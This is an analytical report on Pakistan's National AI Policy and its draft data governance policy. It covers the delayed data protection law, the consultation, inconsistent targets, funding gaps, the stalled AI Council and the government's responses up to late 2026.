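The ministry has suggested more than once that the bill was nearly ready. In March 2025 it asked senators for 14 more days. Ministry representative Ikram ul Haq Qureshi also told a policy seminar that the draft was final and ready for the legislative process, according to The News' *'Pakistan's digital future hinges on data governance reforms'*. In late August 2026, Saifullah Khan was still calling for the law in The Express Tribune, and there is no record of parliament passing it since.

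DRF says the bill's current draft fails to address the privacy of the data that developers use to train AI. The government could avoid the delay by using the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, which lets the National Digital Commission give the Pakistan Digital Authority oversight of AI. But the prime minister can remove the authority's members, so it would be a weak check on the government's own AI.

### What the National Data Governance Policy adds

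In mid-2026, the IT ministry published a draft National Data Governance Policy for data held by public bodies. The draft is stronger on rights than the AI policy. It treats the government as holding data in trust for citizens and gives people the right to know which officials have looked at their records and when. It also proposes a register of automated decision systems and lets citizens ask for a human to review an automated decision. The Digital Rights Foundation praised these ideas in its submission of 13 July.

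The same submission explains why the rights may not work. The draft leaves the supervision of personal data to an authority that a future data protection law would create, so it has the same gap as the AI Directorate. Until then, the Pakistan Digital Authority would issue the rules, approve exceptions, receive reports of data breaches and order corrections, with no independent body to hear appeals. In *A data policy without a spine*, the lawyer Mohsin Saleem Ullah (2026) likes the draft's ideas but likewise criticises it for granting rights that, by its own account, nobody has the legal power to enforce.

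The draft also does not cover personal data held by private companies or specific areas of national security and defence, according to Profit's *govt seeks feedback on draft data governance policy 2026* (2026). The security exemption could leave out much of the surveillance that most worries Khilji and DRF.

DRF also warns that relatives could misuse personal data, a risk that the usual arguments about state surveillance don't cover. Relatives can already visit a NADRA office and ask for information about a family member without that person's consent. If central registers and access logs make such information easier to get, an abusive husband could use them to trace a wife who has left him. DRF wants the data exchange to let people keep their records confidential from relatives.

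It also warns of trouble in court. Kenya's High Court halted a national digital identity scheme in 2021 because the government had not done a data protection assessment, and a Jamaican court struck down an entire identity law in 2019 for weak privacy safeguards. These rulings do not bind Pakistani judges, but they show that building the system before the privacy rules are in place can delay a government's plans.

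### Who took part in the consultation

DRF says the ministry excluded civil society from the core consultation on the AI policy and did not disclose whom it consulted or how it used their comments. Khilji agrees and adds that no parliamentary committee debated the policy.

Salman gave the opposite account on 3 August 2025, writing that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors" and that his committee included experts from government, technology firms, universities, civil society and the armed forces. He also named outside bodies that took part, including the telecom and media regulators, Google, UNESCO and the mobile company Jazz, but he listed no digital rights groups.

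The policy's acknowledgements list thirteen committee members, none identified as representing a digital rights organisation. Four represent government bodies, including the IT ministry and the Higher Education Commission, and five come from universities and research institutes. Three others are from P@SHA, Mishal Pakistan and an AI training programme. The last member, Madiha Latif, is listed without an affiliation, so she may be the civil society representative Salman had in mind.

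DRF is right about the committee, but "excluded" is too strong for the whole process, since DRF sent the ministry detailed comments on the 2023 draft. The claim that the policy names none of the participants is also wrong. Khilji says that the dialogue left out the health and education sectors, but the committee included several academics and the director of a health data centre at Aga Khan University.

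Nobody outside the ministry can check whether the comments changed anything. The ministry could publish the submissions with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Salman's assurance that it "invited and incorporated" wider feedback is not a substitute for such a record.

People outside digital rights groups also raised concerns. At a meeting in August 2025 organised by the research group IRADA, Humaira Mufti of the National Commission on the Status of Women, a state body, said the policy did too little against disinformation aimed at women. Hamza Khan of UNESCO, which had reviewed the policy, said Pakistan's right-to-information laws needed rethinking for AI, as Dawn reported.

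The ministry did better with the data governance policy. It sent out a questionnaire on ten topics, and DRF welcomed its commitment to an open consultation.

### DRF's study of December 2025

DRF then studied what people thought of AI. Khan's study used eleven focus groups with 79 journalists and students from across the country, four expert interviews, and a voluntary survey that 60 of the focus group participants answered. In the survey, 65 per cent worried about losing their privacy, 63 per cent about disinformation and 50 per cent about AI-assisted censorship.

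These percentages represent 39, 38 and 30 people. The respondents were not a random sample, and journalists have more reason than most to fear censorship, so the figures are not a reliable guide to what Pakistanis in general think. The News applied the 65 per cent to the study's "participants", although only 60 of the 79 had answered the survey, which made the figure look slightly better supported than it was. The study's tables also give different totals for the women in the focus groups, 31 in one and 26 in another.

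The study's focus groups ran from May to August 2025, and most of the sessions it quotes took place before the cabinet approved the policy. The survey therefore measures general worries about technology and cannot show opposition to Khawaja's plan. The respondents were not hostile to AI, and 85 per cent agreed that it was a great tool for journalists. Only 27 per cent picked state or corporate surveillance as a concern, far fewer than picked privacy.

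In the study, a journalist in Peshawar said people were using AI-generated videos to settle scores in the sectarian conflict in Kurram. A student from Swat described fake images of local women, some of whom had never been online. The AI policy's training courses for women would not help someone in that position. Its guidelines on generative AI might help, but they depend on the missing directorate.

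### The ministry's answers

The *Islamabad AI Declaration*, issued by the Ministry of IT and Telecom and dated 9 February 2026, is the ministry's fullest statement of principles since the policy. Its nine principles address several of the criticisms, though it mentions none of the critics. Decisions "of public consequence" are to stay under accountable human oversight, with review and due process. Data handling is to uphold privacy and the dignity of every citizen. Government AI systems are to be "explainable, auditable, and proportionate to risk", particularly those that affect public rights.

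That last principle improves on the AI policy because it is based on a system's effects on people instead of how advanced the system is. The declaration also refers to the Constitution, which the policy never does. But it has no risk tiers or banned uses, and it omits the public register and outside auditors promised in clause 3.2. It names no regulator, sets no deadline and doesn't mention the data protection bill. Citizens could not enforce it in court.

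Khawaja has said little on these points. At the launch she promised to protect citizens' data from cyber threats, but that does not address the complaint about the state's own use of the data. According to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Public feedback window closes on draft National Data Governance Policy 2026*, she said in July 2026 that the ministry would formally bring the data governance policy into effect once it had reviewed the feedback. In November she described the policy as still in development. There is no public record of her replying to the foundation's analysis or Khilji's article, or explaining why her ministry put the AI regulator under a commission that does not exist.

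## Targets, money and delay in the National AI Policy

The government has not set up the AI regulator or carried out some other parts of the National AI Policy. Economists, newspaper editors and a member of the drafting committee have doubted that it can implement the policy, and many of the ministry's own figures support their doubts.

### Targets that disagree

The government published targets in the policy's clauses, in its action matrix, and in the announcement on the day the cabinet approved the policy. The targets differ in all three, even though the clauses and the matrix are parts of the same document from the Ministry of IT and Telecom.

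| Target | Clauses | Action matrix | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in AI | 200,000 a year | 1 million by 2027 | 1 million by 2030 |
| Civic AI projects | no figure | 50 by 2026 | 50,000 within five years |
| Firms using the regulatory sandbox by 2027 | 20 in clause 3.8, 50 in clause 5.5 | 50 | no figure |
| AI patents | 400 a year | 1,000 or 2,000 by 2026 | no figure |
| Research projects funded | 400 a year | 1,000 by 2026 | no figure |
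| Universities and institutes given computing power | 100 | 150 by 2025, and again by 2026 | no figure |

The training clause fits the announcement. At 200,000 people a year, the ministry would reach one million in mid-2030 if it had started on the day of the approval. By the end of 2027, the matrix's deadline, it would have trained about half a million. The texts also cover different people: any individual in the clause, IT graduates in the matrix and AI professionals in the announcement. A short online course could be enough to train an individual under the clause, but not to produce an AI professional.

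The target of 50,000 civic projects by 2030 is a thousand times the 50 that the matrix lists for the end of 2026. Part of the gap may be due to different definitions, because the matrix describes its 50 projects as "national scale" and the 50,000 could include much smaller ones. But reaching the 2030 target would still take more than 12,000 new projects a year, and the policy plans to fund only 400 research projects a year.

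Careless editing probably explains most of the other inconsistencies. The higher sandbox figure comes from the fifth pillar, whose introduction calls it "Pillar IV", apparently a leftover from an earlier version. The two patent figures are in the same row of the matrix. These are small mistakes, but the AI Council is supposed to review progress against the targets. If 30 firms had used the sandbox by 2027, the council could call that a success under clause 3.8 or a failure under clause 5.5.

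### Deadlines, schools and connections

In August 2025, the Digital Rights Foundation called the matrix's goals overly ambitious and sometimes impractical because eight months of 2025 had already passed. Its example was the first target, making 90 per cent of internet users aware of AI, which is hard to reach but isn't due until 2026.

The policy's matrix sets a target of giving 150 academic institutions data and computing power by 2025. The Centres of Excellence are responsible for this, but they aren't due to exist until 2026, so the deadline was already impossible to meet when the cabinet approved it. The matrix repeats the target five rows later with a 2026 deadline, which may be an unfinished correction.

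Usama Khilji objected in Dawn that the policy would bring AI into school curricula when 1,482 government schools in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province reportedly have no computer lab. He also pointed to a three-week shutdown of mobile internet across Balochistan in August 2025 and to the lack of any plan for updating an AI curriculum as the technology changes. The matrix has no target for school computers, so the ministry of education could meet the 2026 deadline by rewriting the syllabus, even if pupils in those schools still had nothing to practise on.

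The policy also gives little detail on internet access. The introduction to the infrastructure pillar promises a "connectivity backbone", but the pillar's five clauses cover computing, data, regional hubs, cloud services and sandboxes. In an August 2025 editorial, Business Recorder made fast broadband its first demand. It also noted that Pakistan's first AI data centre had opened only that June and that much public data was still on paper.

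The same editorial argued that AI development and censorship "simply cannot co-exist", and blamed the firewall, VPN restrictions and throttling for driving away investment. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, as the editorial's own discussion of China suggests. The editorial is more convincing when it argues that China could block foreign services only after decades of building its own platforms and science education, which Pakistan has not done.

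### What the grants would cost

The policy puts prices on only a few of its promises. The Centres of Excellence are to fund at least 400 projects a year with up to 1 million rupees each, and at least 200 theses and research papers with up to 200,000 rupees each:

- 400 projects × Rs1 million = Rs400 million
- 200 theses and papers × Rs200,000 = Rs40 million

The total is Rs440 million a year, or about $1.6 million at roughly 280 rupees to the dollar. This assumes the minimum number of grants, each at its maximum standard rate, though the policy also allows "any other agreed amount" for a project.

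The money is to come from the National AI Fund, which would receive 30 per cent of Ignite's research and development fund. The policy doesn't give the size of Ignite's fund. For the 30 per cent share to cover the grants alone, Ignite would need nearly Rs1.5 billion a year for research and development.

The grants are also among the policy's cheaper promises. The internships, scholarships, student loans and computing centres would all cost extra. Paying each of the 20,000 interns a year an illustrative Rs25,000 a month for two months would cost Rs1 billion, more than twice as much as all the grants. Each grant is also small for its purpose. A project that receives the full Rs1 million, about $3,600, is supposed to reach the prototype stage and become commercially viable.

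Amir Jahangir, who sat on the policy's drafting committee, wrote in The News within a week of its approval that the financing model was underdeveloped and that Ignite's money would not be enough to build competitive AI capacity. The note about him under the article, *Pakistan's AI moment* (2025), doesn't mention his role on the committee. He wanted the government to add venture capital, development finance and investment from Pakistanis abroad. He also asked for a public dashboard of results because, in his experience, progress reports on technology tend to get lost in the bureaucracy.

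*Will AI Transform Pakistan?* (Islam, 2025), a brief published by the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, is more favourable. It calls the policy timely but lists funding, electricity, internet access and overly ambitious expectations among its weaknesses. The brief recommends "slightly" raising research and development funding to 0.5 per cent of GDP. In an economy of about $400 billion, that would be about $2 billion a year, a large increase for a government that planned to start with a share of one technology fund.

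The Digital Rights Foundation was more worried about who would spend the money. The policy doesn't specify who will sit on the fund's committee, how it will make decisions or what happens if someone misuses the money. It also directs some funding to "national interest" work without defining the term. The foundation fears this could let officials favour projects for political reasons.

### The stalled AI Council

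On 6 February 2026, half a year after the policy's approval, ProPakistani published an article headlined *Govt Forms Pakistan’s First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding*. But the article said that the ministry had received most of the nominations and expected the rest shortly, and that formal notification would follow.

The next day, Dawn's *Implementation of AI policy falters months after approval* (2026) reported that the government had put the council on hold. Officials said its structure was "too bureaucratic" and had too few AI experts from Pakistan and abroad. They also said no province had formally answered a request for input. Of the six pillars, only awareness was progressing, mainly through Indus AI Week, an event due to open in Islamabad a few days later.

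The Express Tribune's *Foreign experts to join AI council* (2026) gave the same explanation and confirmed that the government had not notified the council. All three reports could be right if the ministry was collecting nominations for the original council when someone decided to change its membership.

The officials' concern about the membership was reasonable, since the members would include about ten officials but only four outside experts and a few sector representatives. But Khawaja's ministry wrote the list and had six months to notice the problem. Neither newspaper quoted her on it.

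In August 2025, the Digital Rights Foundation said that the council had no basis in law, no rules for appointing members or taking votes, and no power to make anyone comply. Adding more outside experts, even distinguished foreign specialists, would not fix these problems, and the council would still only be able to give advice.

Dawn's editorial *Stalled rollout* (2026) told the provinces to "break their silence", because education, farming and healthcare are largely under their control. Business Recorder's editorial *AI policy stuck in limbo* (2026) called their failure to reply a "glaring dereliction of duty". This criticism seems unfair, because according to The Express Tribune the ministry had asked for the provinces' views only about a month earlier. If so, the federal government had waited about five months before asking.

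The two editorials were fairer about the harm of delay. Dawn argued that banks, telecom companies, hospitals and government offices were already using AI, so bad habits could take hold before any standards existed. Business Recorder complained that funding and delivery plans were still missing and that unclear rules were deterring investors in data centres.

Little firm news of the council appeared after that. In September 2026, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* relayed a European Times report that the government had yet to establish it. This is weak evidence, since an Indian news agency was summarising another outlet's criticism of Pakistan, but it fits everything reported in February. The council probably still did not exist more than a year after the approval.

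The IT ministry has gained some of the coordinating role that the policy intended for the council. *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI* (Malik, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that federal bodies must now consult the ministry on digital policy decisions. The rule applies only to federal bodies, so it does not solve the problem of the provinces.

### The $1 billion and the budget

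The government's main answer on funding is the $1 billion for AI that it promised during AI Week in February 2026, as these complaints were appearing. In October, the minister for parliamentary affairs, Tariq Fazal Chaudhry, told the Senate that the sum would be invested by 2030, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026).

Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) described a National AI Ecosystem Development Programme that would run from 2026 to 2031. At the same exchange rate, Rs283 billion is almost exactly $1 billion, so the promise probably refers to this programme. The government proposed Rs185 million for the first year, 2026–27, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

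Two days after that report, the programme went before the Central Development Working Party, the federal panel that screens development projects. Pakistan Today's *CDWP Approves Rs34.74b Projects, Sends Rs431b to ECNEC* (2026) reported that the panel sent it on for final approval at a cost of Rs13 billion, for feasibility studies and planning. The smaller sum may be for a first phase. The panel also forwarded a separate Rs7.93 billion data centre for AI. It is unclear whether either project received final approval, but Chaudhry was still calling the programme "upcoming" at the end of October.

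The proposed 2026–27 development budget also included Rs525 million for an existing scheme, the National AI Advancement Initiative, according to ProPakistani's *Govt Sets Aside Rs. 16.29 Billion for IT Parks, AI and Startups* (2026). With the new programme's Rs185 million, the total is about Rs710 million, or $2.5 million. The promised $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, would be $200 million a year, so the two items equal a little over 1 per cent of one year's share. One technology park in Islamabad was to get nearly ten times their combined amount.

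The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because large projects often start slowly and these two items exclude Ignite's money, private investment and any spending on the new data centre. Still, the government has promised $1 billion, and the AI spending it proposed for the first year was a tiny fraction of that.

Baig had argued in Dawn on 12 June, just as the budget was coming out, that spending in 2026–27 would prove the government's ambition better than another policy launch could. Baig named electricity, computing, universities, digitisation and data protection as the things to fund. Of these, computing did best, with the planned data centre. ProPakistani's incomplete list of budget items included Rs330 million for cyber security but nothing specifically for data protection.

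Baig also criticised the government for setting aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for AI data centres and Bitcoin mining together, as if the two were equally important to the country.

### Khawaja's account in November 2026

Khawaja gave her fullest reply at the Margalla Dialogue conference in November 2026, though she did not name her critics. According to The Express Tribune, she said the $1 billion would go to infrastructure, skills, innovation and connectivity. She also said one million young people would receive AI training and Pakistan would produce at least 10,000 AI doctorates over five years.

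If the five years also cover the training and began at AI Week, the deadline for reaching one million people is now early 2031. It was 2027 in the matrix and 2030 in the announcement. The target of 10,000 doctorates is even more ambitious. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so nearly all the students would have to start in the first two years, about 5,000 a year. The AI policy offers 3,000 scholarships a year, which also have to cover other postgraduate degrees.

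She described a plan to give government, industry and start-ups access to computing power inside Pakistan. She cited an 8.5-megawatt data centre planned by Sky47 and investments that two private groups were exploring. The clearest sign of progress is a three-year agreement, reported in July, to put Nvidia AI chips in government data centres (Bilal, 2026, *Govt to Upgrade AI Infrastructure Across Public Sector in 3-Year Plan*).

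That agreement lets government bodies use AI without sending sensitive data abroad, but it doesn't help the 150 academic institutions in the matrix. The Express Tribune had reported in February that only three universities had working centres for high-performance computing. The language models the government plans to run on the new chips, including Llama and Qwen, are American or Chinese, and Pakistan has yet to build the model of its own that Khawaja called for in 2025.

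The Centres of Excellence were meant to fill the gap for universities. In late July 2026, Radio Pakistan's *Govt to establish new excellence centres to promote AI* (2026) still described new AI centres as planned. The National AI Fund has the same 2026 deadline as the policy's centres. Neither Khawaja's speech nor Chaudhry's answer, as reported, mentioned the fund, and there is no public sign that it is operating. Khawaja instead mentioned a World Bank-backed "Fund of Funds" for start-ups.

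Her best figures were on connectivity. She said that internet speeds had risen by 60 per cent in two and a half years and that fibre lines now passed more than six million homes, up from fewer than three million. She also cited the launch of 5G and a large increase in the radio spectrum available for mobile service. The comparison starts before the July 2024 slowdown, so a low starting point doesn't exaggerate the gain in speed. These figures are a substantial answer to Business Recorder's complaint about broadband but a weaker one to Khilji's, because a national average can rise while a province is cut off, and a home that a fibre line passes may not be connected to it.

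She also reported progress under the Digital Nation Pakistan Act. The Pakistan Digital Authority was preparing the national masterplan, a data exchange was being piloted, and more than two million people had obtained digital credentials. Credential holders were less than 1 per cent of the population, and the masterplan was still unfinished nearly two years after the Act became law.

The authority was also short of AI expertise. Sheikh (2026) pointed out in *New toy, old system* that in August it was advertising for an adviser to help set up standards and oversight for responsible AI. The authority was therefore not ready to stand in for the missing AI Directorate.
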